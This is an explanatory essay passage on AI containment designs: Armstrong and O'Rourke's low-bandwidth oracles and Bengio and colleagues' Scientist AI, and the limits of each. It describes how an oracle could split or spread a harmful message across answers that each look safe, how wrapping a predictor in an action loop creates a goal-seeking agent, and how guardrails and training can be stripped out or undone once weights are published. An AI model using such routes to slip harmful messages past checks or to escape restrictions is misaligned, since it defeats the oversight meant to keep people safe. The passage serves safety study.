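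Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose its answers only from a list that people have judged safe. If the only options are "yes" and "no", it is hard to see how an answer could persuade anyone to do anything. A longer list makes the oracle more useful, but the designers would have to estimate how short a message must be to be harmless.

Suppose the designers limit each oracle's answer to 5 bits, enough for 32 different answers, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half would come from a safe list, but the two together might form an unsafe message. To prevent this, the designers would have to check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second, but often nobody can check half an answer on its own.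 An oracle's reward must also depend only on its next answer, because otherwise a single oracle could spread a harmful message over a series of harmless answers.

Short answers can still be self-fulfilling, so Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely. For questions where success is hard to judge, such as which research project to fund, they suggest funding the oracle's choice alongside one picked at random and rewarding the oracle based on the difference in their results.

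Drawing one output, or using a quantiliser to pick at random from the better ones, makes rare and extreme outputs less likely, but it doesn't change a hospital plan that the model works out within a single answer. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also warned that asking their own system for plans could bring back the risk of instrumental goals, even though the system has no reward.

### Who has to keep the restrictions?

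Tallinn's worry about connecting a prediction function to a program that acts applies to a finished Scientist AI, because it has to answer questions about the effects of particular actions. A shop owner could use the Predictor to score a language model's plans for raising revenue, carry out the best one, and repeat the process each day. The combined system would pursue a goal, as the pricing program did, without any change to the Predictor.

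Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent this, and that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor isn't. Their guardrail could block harmful plans in the shop owner's loop, but it is part of the scaffold, so anyone who builds another scaffold can leave it out. If training has worked as intended, the Predictor would still give honest estimates and add no aims of its own. The danger would then come from the goal the owner chose, as in Tallinn's example of removing the oxygen from the atmosphere.

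Anyone who has the model's weights can train it with rewards for results, which would undo even consequence-invariant training. A developer can refuse to do this, but a competitor who thinks an agent would earn more could still do it.

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can enforce the guardrail, limit the number of questions and cut off customers whose queries look like an automated loop. It can't control what customers do with the answers they receive. Once it publishes the weights, it can't enforce any of these restrictions on people who download them.
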